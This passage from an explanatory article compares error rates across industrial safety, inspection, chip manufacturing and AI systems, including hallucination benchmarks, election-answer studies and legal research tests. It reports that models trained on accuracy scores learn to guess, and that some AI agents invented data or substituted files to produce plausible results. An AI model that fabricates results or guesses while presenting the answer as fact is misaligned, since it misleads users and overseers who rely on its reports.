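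A bigger problem, which neither of these solves, is that about one unit in ten in the kit is defective. Posset and colleagues say that Knapp's own work allowed up to 25 percent. In production, the share is usually far lower. People miss more targets when targets are rare, as the radiologists did, so an inspector's score on the kit probably overstates the detection rate in routine work, and machines have to beat a somewhat inflated score for the inspectors they replace.

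### How much credit operators get

Safety standards limit how much a plant may rely on its operators, but seldom require it to measure how often they fail. Under IEC 61511, the plant compares the frequency of an accident with a target and counts the protections against it. A protection that fails one time in ten makes the accident ten times less frequent, so it has a risk reduction factor of 10. When the ordinary control system, which runs the process from day to day, serves as a protection, the plant may credit it with a factor of at most 10, according to Ed Marszal of the safety consultancy Kenexis. Chambers (2016), an engineer at the laboratory of the UK's safety regulator, HSE, gives the limit as less than 10 in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, and adds that the control system includes the operators' actions.

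The control system can also cause the trouble. For that case, the standard does not let a plant assume a rate below one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years, according to Kenexis.

Suppose a fuel tank would overflow once in ten years if nobody intervened, and the company's target is once in 10,000 years. An operator who responds to a high-level alarm nine times out of ten reduces the frequency to once in 100 years. Something else has to reduce it by another factor of 100, such as an automatic valve that fails to close no more than once in 100 demands. Further training would not change this calculation, because the cap on credit for the operator's response applies however good the operator is.

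Chambers's example is the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. Before the explosion, tank filling relied on operators to control the process and reduce the risk. Afterward, operators still did both, but an electromechanical system provided a final layer of protection.

The cap is useful because people and control systems rarely fail independently. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, give no credit for an alarm if the same operator caused the problem, since the fatigue, distraction or bad instructions behind the first error may still be present. In the tank example, the automatic valve would then have to provide the whole factor of 1,000. Chambers reports that HSE also gives no credit if the operator relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm. Marszal says that the committee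 for IEC 61511 considered complete independence too restrictive, so the standard lets up to two elements of one accident scenario depend on the control system.

Bridges and colleagues accept a failure probability of 0.1 for an operator's response without further calculation only if all of the following hold:

- the operator has at least 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act;
- there are explicit criteria and instructions for the response;
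- a critical response does not involve several people;
- the operator can see whether the action is working.

If any of these fails, the plant has to calculate the probability or collect its own data.

An error probability of 0.1 is cautious for an ordinary response. SPAR-H, the quick estimation method described earlier, starts at about 0.011 for a diagnosis followed by a simple action. But half of the simulator crews at Halden did not complete their task when the radiation readings had failed. For them, 0.1 would have been far too optimistic, so the conditions matter at least as much as the number. Chambers says that IEC 61511 gives little or no help with including human factors in these calculations, and warns that focusing on estimating the numbers can distract engineers from preventing the errors.

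Nuclear risk assessments have a similar limit for accidents that require several operator actions to fail. If three actions each fail 1 percent of the time, multiplying the probabilities gives one in a million. The NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis* (2005) suggests a minimum of about 1 in 100,000 for the joint probability of all the operator errors in one accident sequence, because unusual, unmodeled events, such as a heart attack, could defeat all of the actions together. This minimum raises the estimate in the example tenfold.

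The floor does not replace an analysis of dependence. If each failure made the next about 50 percent likely, as in THERP's high level of dependence, the joint probability would be about 1 in 400, or 250 times the floor.

### Proving a low error rate

Choosing a tolerable rate is much easier than proving that a process meets it. Suppose a process has an error rate p, and n independent trials produce no errors. The chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that would produce no errors only 5 percent of the time:

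(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

95 percent upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single error in the trials raises the 3 to about 4.7.

| Error rate to demonstrate | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 46 |
| 1 percent | About 300 | About 470 |
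| 0.01 percent | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |
| 3.4 per million | About 880,000 | About 1.4 million |

The pharmacy with 100,000 prescriptions a year could collect 300 trials in little more than a day. To demonstrate an error rate of 0.01 percent, it would need to fill 30,000 prescriptions without an error, which would take nearly four months. Someone would also have to recheck all of them with a method that almost never misses an error, or finding none would be weak evidence of a low error rate.

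A process also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If the pharmacists' true error rate is 0.5 percent, half the limit of 1 percent, they have only a 22 percent chance of filling 300 prescriptions without an error. To pass nine times out of ten, they would need an error rate of about 0.035 percent. A strict test therefore rejects many processes that are good enough, and repeating it until the process passes doesn't show that the process meets the limit.

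By this rule, a sample of 20 containers with no defects shows only that less than about 14 percent of the batch is defective (3 ÷ n is slightly too high for such small samples). A drug maker would need about 4,600 defect-free containers from each batch to show that it meets the usual limit for critical defects, 0.065 percent. An inspector who finds all ten critical defects in a test kit could still have a miss rate as high as 26 percent. The Department of Defense's handbook calls for at least 100 sound sites when the false alarm rate has to be below 1 percent, and at least 1,000 when it has to be below 0.1 percent. Even with no false alarms, these samples show only that the rate is below about 3 percent and 0.3 percent, respectively, at 95 percent confidence.

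A plant could run enough trials to test its operators against the cap in IEC 61511. Bridges and colleagues want plants to keep records of drills, and 29 successful drills in a row would demonstrate a failure rate below 10 percent. Demonstrating a rate below 1 percent would take about 300 drills for each type of emergency, which few plants would run. Operators also usually know when they are in a drill, which is a weakness of simulator sessions too.

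All of these numbers require independent trials under the conditions that matter. Three hundred prescriptions filled by one careful pharmacist on quiet mornings are much better evidence of that pharmacist's error rate on quiet mornings than of a new colleague's on a busy Friday evening. The Department of Defense therefore wants randomly chosen inspectors and realistic specimens.

Testing each layer of a process separately takes fewer trials than testing the whole process, but it can understate the error rate if the layers fail on the same cases. Instead of running 30,000 trials to show a rate of 0.01 percent, the pharmacy could use 300 prescriptions to show that the pharmacists get at most 1 percent wrong, and 300 planted errors to show that a checker misses at most 1 percent. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.01 percent from only 600 trials. But if the checker misses half of the pharmacists'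 real errors, because both misread the same handwriting, the residual error rate could be as high as 0.5 percent, fifty times the target, and the separate tests would not reveal it.

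## Why an error rate of one in three is too high for most products, and when it is not

None of the standards in the previous section forbids an error rate of one in three, although it is more than six times the top of Panko's range for simple mental steps. By the formula for a tolerable error rate, a company that ships 1,000 outputs and accepts one harmful error can tolerate 333 wrong ones if no more than 0.3 percent of them get past its checks and do harm, but few products have checks that good.

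### Where the figure comes from

People mostly quote the one-in-three figure in arguments about artificial intelligence. One source is PersonQA, a set of questions about people that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses to elicit false answers from its models. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that the o3 model gave false answers, which AI researchers call hallucinations, to 33 percent of the questions. The rate was 48 percent for the smaller o4-mini and 16 percent for the older o1.

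OpenAI's explanation is that o3 made more claims overall, so it made more true ones and more false ones. o3 got 59 percent of the questions right and left 8 percent without a right or wrong answer, while o1 got 47 percent right and left 37 percent without either. OpenAI has since retired o3.

*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford University study, tested commercial legal research tools, which search a collection of legal documents and then use a language model to write an answer based on the results. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, the companies selling these tools had promised to avoid hallucinations. The worst performer, a Westlaw tool, hallucinated in about one answer in three. That was still much better than general-purpose chatbots, which hallucinated on 58 to 82 percent of legal questions in an earlier Stanford study.

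Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, twice the length of those from a competing tool, Ask Practical Law AI. A longer answer contains more statements that can be false. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on only about 18 percent of questions, but it gave incomplete answers to another 62 percent. Among the questions each tool answered fully, about 47 percent of Ask Practical Law AI's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 44 percent of Westlaw's.

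### Wrong answers and missing answers

A system that declines to answer is often more useful than one that guesses, but most tests do not reward declining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. If it guesses a date, it has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, but if it admits that it doesn't know, it scores nothing. Developers who train and choose models by their share of right answers therefore end up with models that guess.

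OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. They answered nearly the same share correctly, but one was wrong nearly three times as often because it almost never declined to answer.

The newest comparable figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and business from the company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result. It got 79 percent of the questions right, and its net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, was 67, so it got about 12 percent wrong.

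| System and test | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, PersonQA | 47 percent | 16 percent | 37 percent | 25 percent |
| o3, PersonQA | 59 percent | 33 percent | 8 percent | 36 percent |
| o4-mini, PersonQA | 36 percent | 48 percent | 16 percent | 57 percent |
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24 percent | 75 percent | 1 percent | 76 percent |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22 percent | 26 percent | 52 percent | 54 percent |
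| Westlaw's tool, legal questions | 42 percent | 33 percent | 25 percent | 44 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2, AA-Omniscience | 79 percent | 12 percent | 9 percent | 13 percent |

Because the tests differ in difficulty, rates from different tests don't show exactly how much the systems have improved. The name of a rate can also mislead. Artificial Analysis defines "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all answers that were not right. For Claude Fable 5.2, this is 12 out of 21, or about 57 percent. Comparing that with o3's 33 percent would misleadingly suggest that the newer model is much worse. The lowest rates on this measure are 4 percent, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models, and 8 percent, for a very small model that presumably declines most of the questions.

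Companies' own reports are hard to compare too. In a test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra made substantially fewer errors than the previous model on conversations in which users had reported a factual error, but OpenAI warns that error rates on such conversations are far higher than in ordinary use. Fortune (2026) reports that, for Astra's launch, OpenAI published the best score the model reached at any setting for how long it reasons. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests.

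A rate of about one in three also appears in a broader measure of office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 ratings of AI output from people who had done the job in question. For tasks that take a person three to four hours, the share of outputs that a manager would accept without edits rose from about 50 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Not all of the other 35 percent were failures, because scores of 4 to 6 on the 9-point scale meant that the output was useful after editing.

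The share of outputs that pass depends heavily on the pass mark. For a task of about three and a half hours, the fitted curves, averaged over all the models, give roughly 59 percent of outputs as minimally sufficient or better, 48 percent as average or better, and 25 percent as superior. Mertens and colleagues also found that the acceptable share varied by field, from 47 percent in legal work to 73 percent in the text-based parts of installation and repair.

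### Answers about voting

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven AI services common voter questions, using the exact wording of Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner, the nonprofit's founder, reports the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026).

| What the nonprofit counted | Share of answers |
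|---|---|
| All questions: at least one clear factual error | 5.1 percent |
| All questions: a clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9 percent |
| Questions on how to vote: wrong or outdated on a stated fact | 13.9 percent |
| Questions on how to vote: could mislead a voter | 5.9 percent |
| Questions on how to vote, Claude: wrong or outdated | 1 in 3 |
| Questions on how to vote, Copilot: wrong or outdated | 1 in 4 |
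| Questions on how to vote, ChatGPT: wrong or outdated | 1 in 10 |

Both 5 percent and one in three are therefore correct descriptions of the same project. If the seven services each gave about the same number of answers, the four not listed in the table were wrong about 7 percent of the time on average. Errors depended more on the service than on the question, and Claude and Microsoft's Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors. The fourth row is probably the most important for voters, because it counts answers that could make somebody miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Fewer than half of the wrong answers were that serious.

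Gardner says that if AI systems cannot get simple facts straight, "they should not be in the business of providing them". She was talking about all the services together, including those with error rates well below one in three. Similar verdicts go back to at least 2024, when Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that a majority of testers had judged about half of the chatbots' answers inaccurate, and quoted the view that chatbots were "not ready for prime time".

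Other counts from 2026 are higher than Gardner's. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Wilkins's *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (2026) reports that chatbots got basic information wrong at rates as high as 48 percent in a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides. A voter guide contains many facts, so an error rate per guide would be high even for a system that rarely got a single fact wrong.

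Some experts are more positive about similar rates. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three quarters of the time. Caulfield, one of the experts NPR consulted, said that a teacher whose students did that well with a search engine would be "ecstatic". Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people should consider the alternative, since most voters will not spend hours at the county clerk's office. He said he would have recommended an ordinary internet search over a chatbot a year earlier, but that chatbots were becoming more accurate.

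A better design is available for questions about voting rules, because official records contain the correct answers. ChatGPT now gives voting information that the organization Democracy Works compiles with state and local election officials, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). A system that looks up a deadline in such a list is far less likely to get it wrong than one that composes an answer from whatever web pages it finds. Declining to answer is also safer than guessing, but it leaves some voters without the information they need. In Gardner's data, 32 percent of answers to Spanish questions about voting were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

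### What a wrong third costs

In *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, the consultant John D. Cook suggests judging an AI tool by the cost of an error and the cost of checking for one. The worst products are those for which both costs are high. If a product is wrong one time in three, its buyer pays a lot for errors, for checking, or for both.

In a hypothetical example, a company needs summaries of 1,000 contracts. A paralegal who costs $1 a minute takes 20 minutes to write each summary and gets 2 percent of them wrong. Correcting a wrong summary after it reaches a client costs $300 on average. An AI system can write the summaries for 10 cents each. The paralegal then spends five minutes checking each one against its contract. He catches 80 percent of the wrong ones, never rejects a good one, and makes no new errors when he rewrites those he catches.

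| | Written by hand | AI, 5 percent wrong | AI, 33 percent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | $20,000 | $100 | $100 |
| Checking | None | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Rewriting the errors found | None | $800 | $5,280 |
| Errors that reach clients | $6,000 | $3,000 | $19,800 |
| Total | $26,000 | $8,900 | $30,180 |

The system with the 5 percent error rate costs two thirds less than doing the work by hand, and the other costs more. The two would cost the same to run and check. Nearly four fifths of the difference in cost comes from errors that the paralegal misses, and most of the rest comes from rewriting. With these numbers, AI costs more than writing by hand once it gets more than about 27 percent of the summaries wrong.

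That threshold depends heavily on the detection rate. If the paralegal found 95 percent of the wrong summaries, the total for the worse system would drop to $16,320, and it would be well worth using. If he found 60 percent, which is what people averaged on spreadsheet errors, the total would rise to $48,660, while the better system would cost only $11,700. If nobody checked anything, the better system would cost $15,100, which is still cheaper than writing by hand, and the worse one would cost $99,100. A product with a 5 percent error rate can therefore be worth using even if the buyer checks carelessly, but at 33 percent the buyer has to be very good at finding errors.

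The example is slightly unfair to the worse system, because a paralegal who finds an error in every third summary will probably stay more alert than one who finds an error in every twentieth. But the figures for 60 percent detection show that the better system would still be better even if the paralegal checked its summaries much less carefully.

Checking AI output also takes longer than buyers tend to expect. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded people doing 16 office tasks with whatever software they liked. Those who used AI for parts of their usual routine worked 24.3 percent faster, but those who handed the work over to AI were 17.7 percent slower, largely because they had to check and debug the results. If checking takes as long as doing the job, the product saves no time, whatever its price, as when a voter has to look up the registration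 deadline on the county's website to find out whether the chatbot got it right.

If users could see which third of a product's answers was wrong, they could ignore it and use the rest. Since they can't, they have to check everything or trust everything. Cook's example is a system that names Chicago as the capital of Illinois. Anyone would notice if it said Seattle, but Chicago is plausible. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* makes the same point about election answers, which look authoritative and come with citations whether or not they are right. Most voters won't check these answers, because nothing in them gives a reason to.

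At an error rate of one in three, a person who relies on ten answers has a 98 percent chance of relying on at least one wrong one. The chance of an error grows in the same way when a product uses its own earlier output as input, even if the user asks only one question.

### Products that mostly fail

Chip factories routinely live with failure rates of one in three, and with worse ones when a manufacturing process is new. A factory prints many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon, and one speck of dust can ruin a copy. If flaws land at random, with an average of D per square centimeter, the share of chips of area A that work is

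yield = e^(−A × D)

At 0.4 flaws per square centimeter, 67 percent of one-square-centimeter chips work, so about one in three is defective. At the same flaw density, 20 percent of chips four times as large work. Yields improve as engineers find and remove the sources of flaws, but companies start selling chips long before that work is finished.

They can do so because a machine tests every chip by feeding it signals and comparing the output with the known correct response. A bad chip costs the factory only what it cost to make. If the factory spends $20 on each chip, good or bad, a good one costs about $21 at a yield of 95 percent and $30 at a yield of 67 percent. That is 42 percent more, which buyers of a new, faster chip may be willing to pay. In the contract example, raising the error rate from 5 to 33 percent more than tripled the cost. Manufacturers can sometimes recover part of the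 loss by switching off a faulty section and selling the chip as a cheaper model.

A low yield also lets more bad chips through to customers. Under a standard approximation in chip testing, where T is the share of possible faults that the test covers,

share of shipped chips that are bad = 1 − yield^(1 − T)

With a test that covers 99 percent of faults, about 0.05 percent of shipped chips are bad if the yield is 95 percent, and 0.4 percent if it is 67 percent. The factory with the lower yield therefore ships bad chips at eight times the rate, and needs a better test to match the other's quality. Even here, one failure in three is tolerable only because the test is far better than any human inspector in the earlier sections.

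Much higher failure rates are acceptable when an AI system writes mathematical proofs that a program can check. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. If the system writes a hundred faulty proofs of a theorem, the checker will reject them all, and only some computing time is lost. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the system will need 100 attempts on average, and 300 attempts will all fail only about 5 percent of the time. In practice the attempts are not independent, since a theorem that is too hard for the system once will probably be too hard again. The user is then left with an unsolved problem, but is not misled by a faulty proof.

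A proof checker cannot verify that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. If somebody writes "greater than" where the theorem needs "greater than or equal to", the checker will accept a proof of the wrong theorem. A person has to read the statement and check that the proof doesn't add an extra axiom. Both tasks usually take much less time than reading the proof, so they are a good use of a careful person's time.

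Computer programs fall somewhere between proofs and contract summaries. Automatic tests can reject faulty code as easily as a checker rejects a faulty proof, but only for the behavior that the tests cover. Cook says that errors in code can cause a little trouble or a lot, depending on who asked for the code and what it is for. An experienced programmer who could have written the code himself can find and fix the errors fairly easily, but someone who can't program should not generate code for a safety-critical system. Pictures are the easiest case, and Cook calls them an ideal task for AI because an image is right if it looks right to the person who wanted it. Throwing away one picture in three takes the user only a few seconds.

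### Comparing AI with people

Skeptics often cite AI systems' errors as evidence that the systems understand nothing. Some defenders reply that the same argument would show that people understand nothing either, and that the debate usually omits human error rates or tacitly assumes they are zero. They point to Panko's collection, which includes an error rate of about 1.5 percent for people multiplying five-digit numbers, a task AI systems can now do without error.

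The reply helps with understanding but is less helpful in deciding whether to use a product, because the figures people compare have different units. Panko's 5 percent is a rate per step, while the 33 percent on PersonQA is per question. A person who gets 5 percent of steps wrong in an eight-step job will get the whole job wrong 34 percent of the time. Anyone who calls a system unusable because it fails one time in three should first find out how often people fail at the same complete task.

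Few tests directly compare AI products with the professionals who do the same work. Vals AI's *VLAIR* did so in October 2025, testing lawyers and four AI products on 200 questions in US legal research. According to LawNext (2025), three of the products were built for lawyers and the fourth was ChatGPT. An answer counted as accurate only if it was substantively correct and contained nothing incorrect. Xira reports that the lawyers averaged 71 percent accuracy and the products between 79 and 81 percent.

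The lawyers on this test had an error rate of nearly one in three. The test had 200 questions, so each score is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. The gap between the lawyers and AI is therefore probably real but could be small, and the ranking among the four products is not meaningful. The legal products also failed to answer some questions. Still, on these numbers, a firm that refused to use AI for legal research because it was wrong one time in five would be choosing people who were wrong more often.

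The gap was much wider in Microsoft's study of hard medical cases, where physicians with reference materials were wrong more than three times as often as the AI system. But on Wang and colleagues' office tasks, AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves) did worse work than people, though they finished 88 percent faster and at less than a tenth of the cost. Those agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are much better. The finding most likely to still hold is how the agents failed. When they couldn't read a file the user had supplied, some fetched a different one, and some invented data to produce a plausible result.

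A person who can't open a file will usually ask for another copy instead of inventing a table. An error rate doesn't reflect this difference, because it counts an invented table and a misplaced decimal point as one error each. The seriousness of errors matters as much as their number, and Gardner's separate count of answers that could mislead a voter is a sensible way to measure it. Vals AI's definition of accuracy doesn't separate serious errors from minor ones, so the lawyers' 29 percent and the products' 20 percent could contain very different proportions of serious errors.

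A high error rate is also easier to accept when the errors are predictable. A partner in a law firm learns which junior lawyer is weak on tax and checks that lawyer's tax work. Similarly, if a third of an AI system's answers were wrong but all the wrong ones concerned local deadlines, a user who knew this could look up the deadlines and trust the rest. People's errors vary from person to person, but an AI model that answers the same question for a million users may give them all the same wrong answer. Asking it twice, or asking a colleague who uses it, is therefore a poor check. However, a company that finds such an error can correct it for everybody at once.

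In professional work, whether an error rate is acceptable often depends on who is held responsible for wrong answers, which defenders of AI seldom discuss. Stanford HAI describes a New York lawyer who faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. An April 2026 article in Fortune reports that the consulting firm Deloitte delivered two reports full of fabrications to government clients in Australia and Canada, and that a law firm apologized publicly for invented citations in a bankruptcy filing. In these cases, the people who had signed the work bore the embarrassment, as they would have if a junior employee had made the error.

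A lawyer who is responsible for a brief has a reason to check every citation and can bill the client for the time. A voter using a chatbot has no legal training and isn't paid to check its answers. According to The Next Web, AI companies have responded by describing their chatbots as auxiliary sources, which leaves the checking to users.
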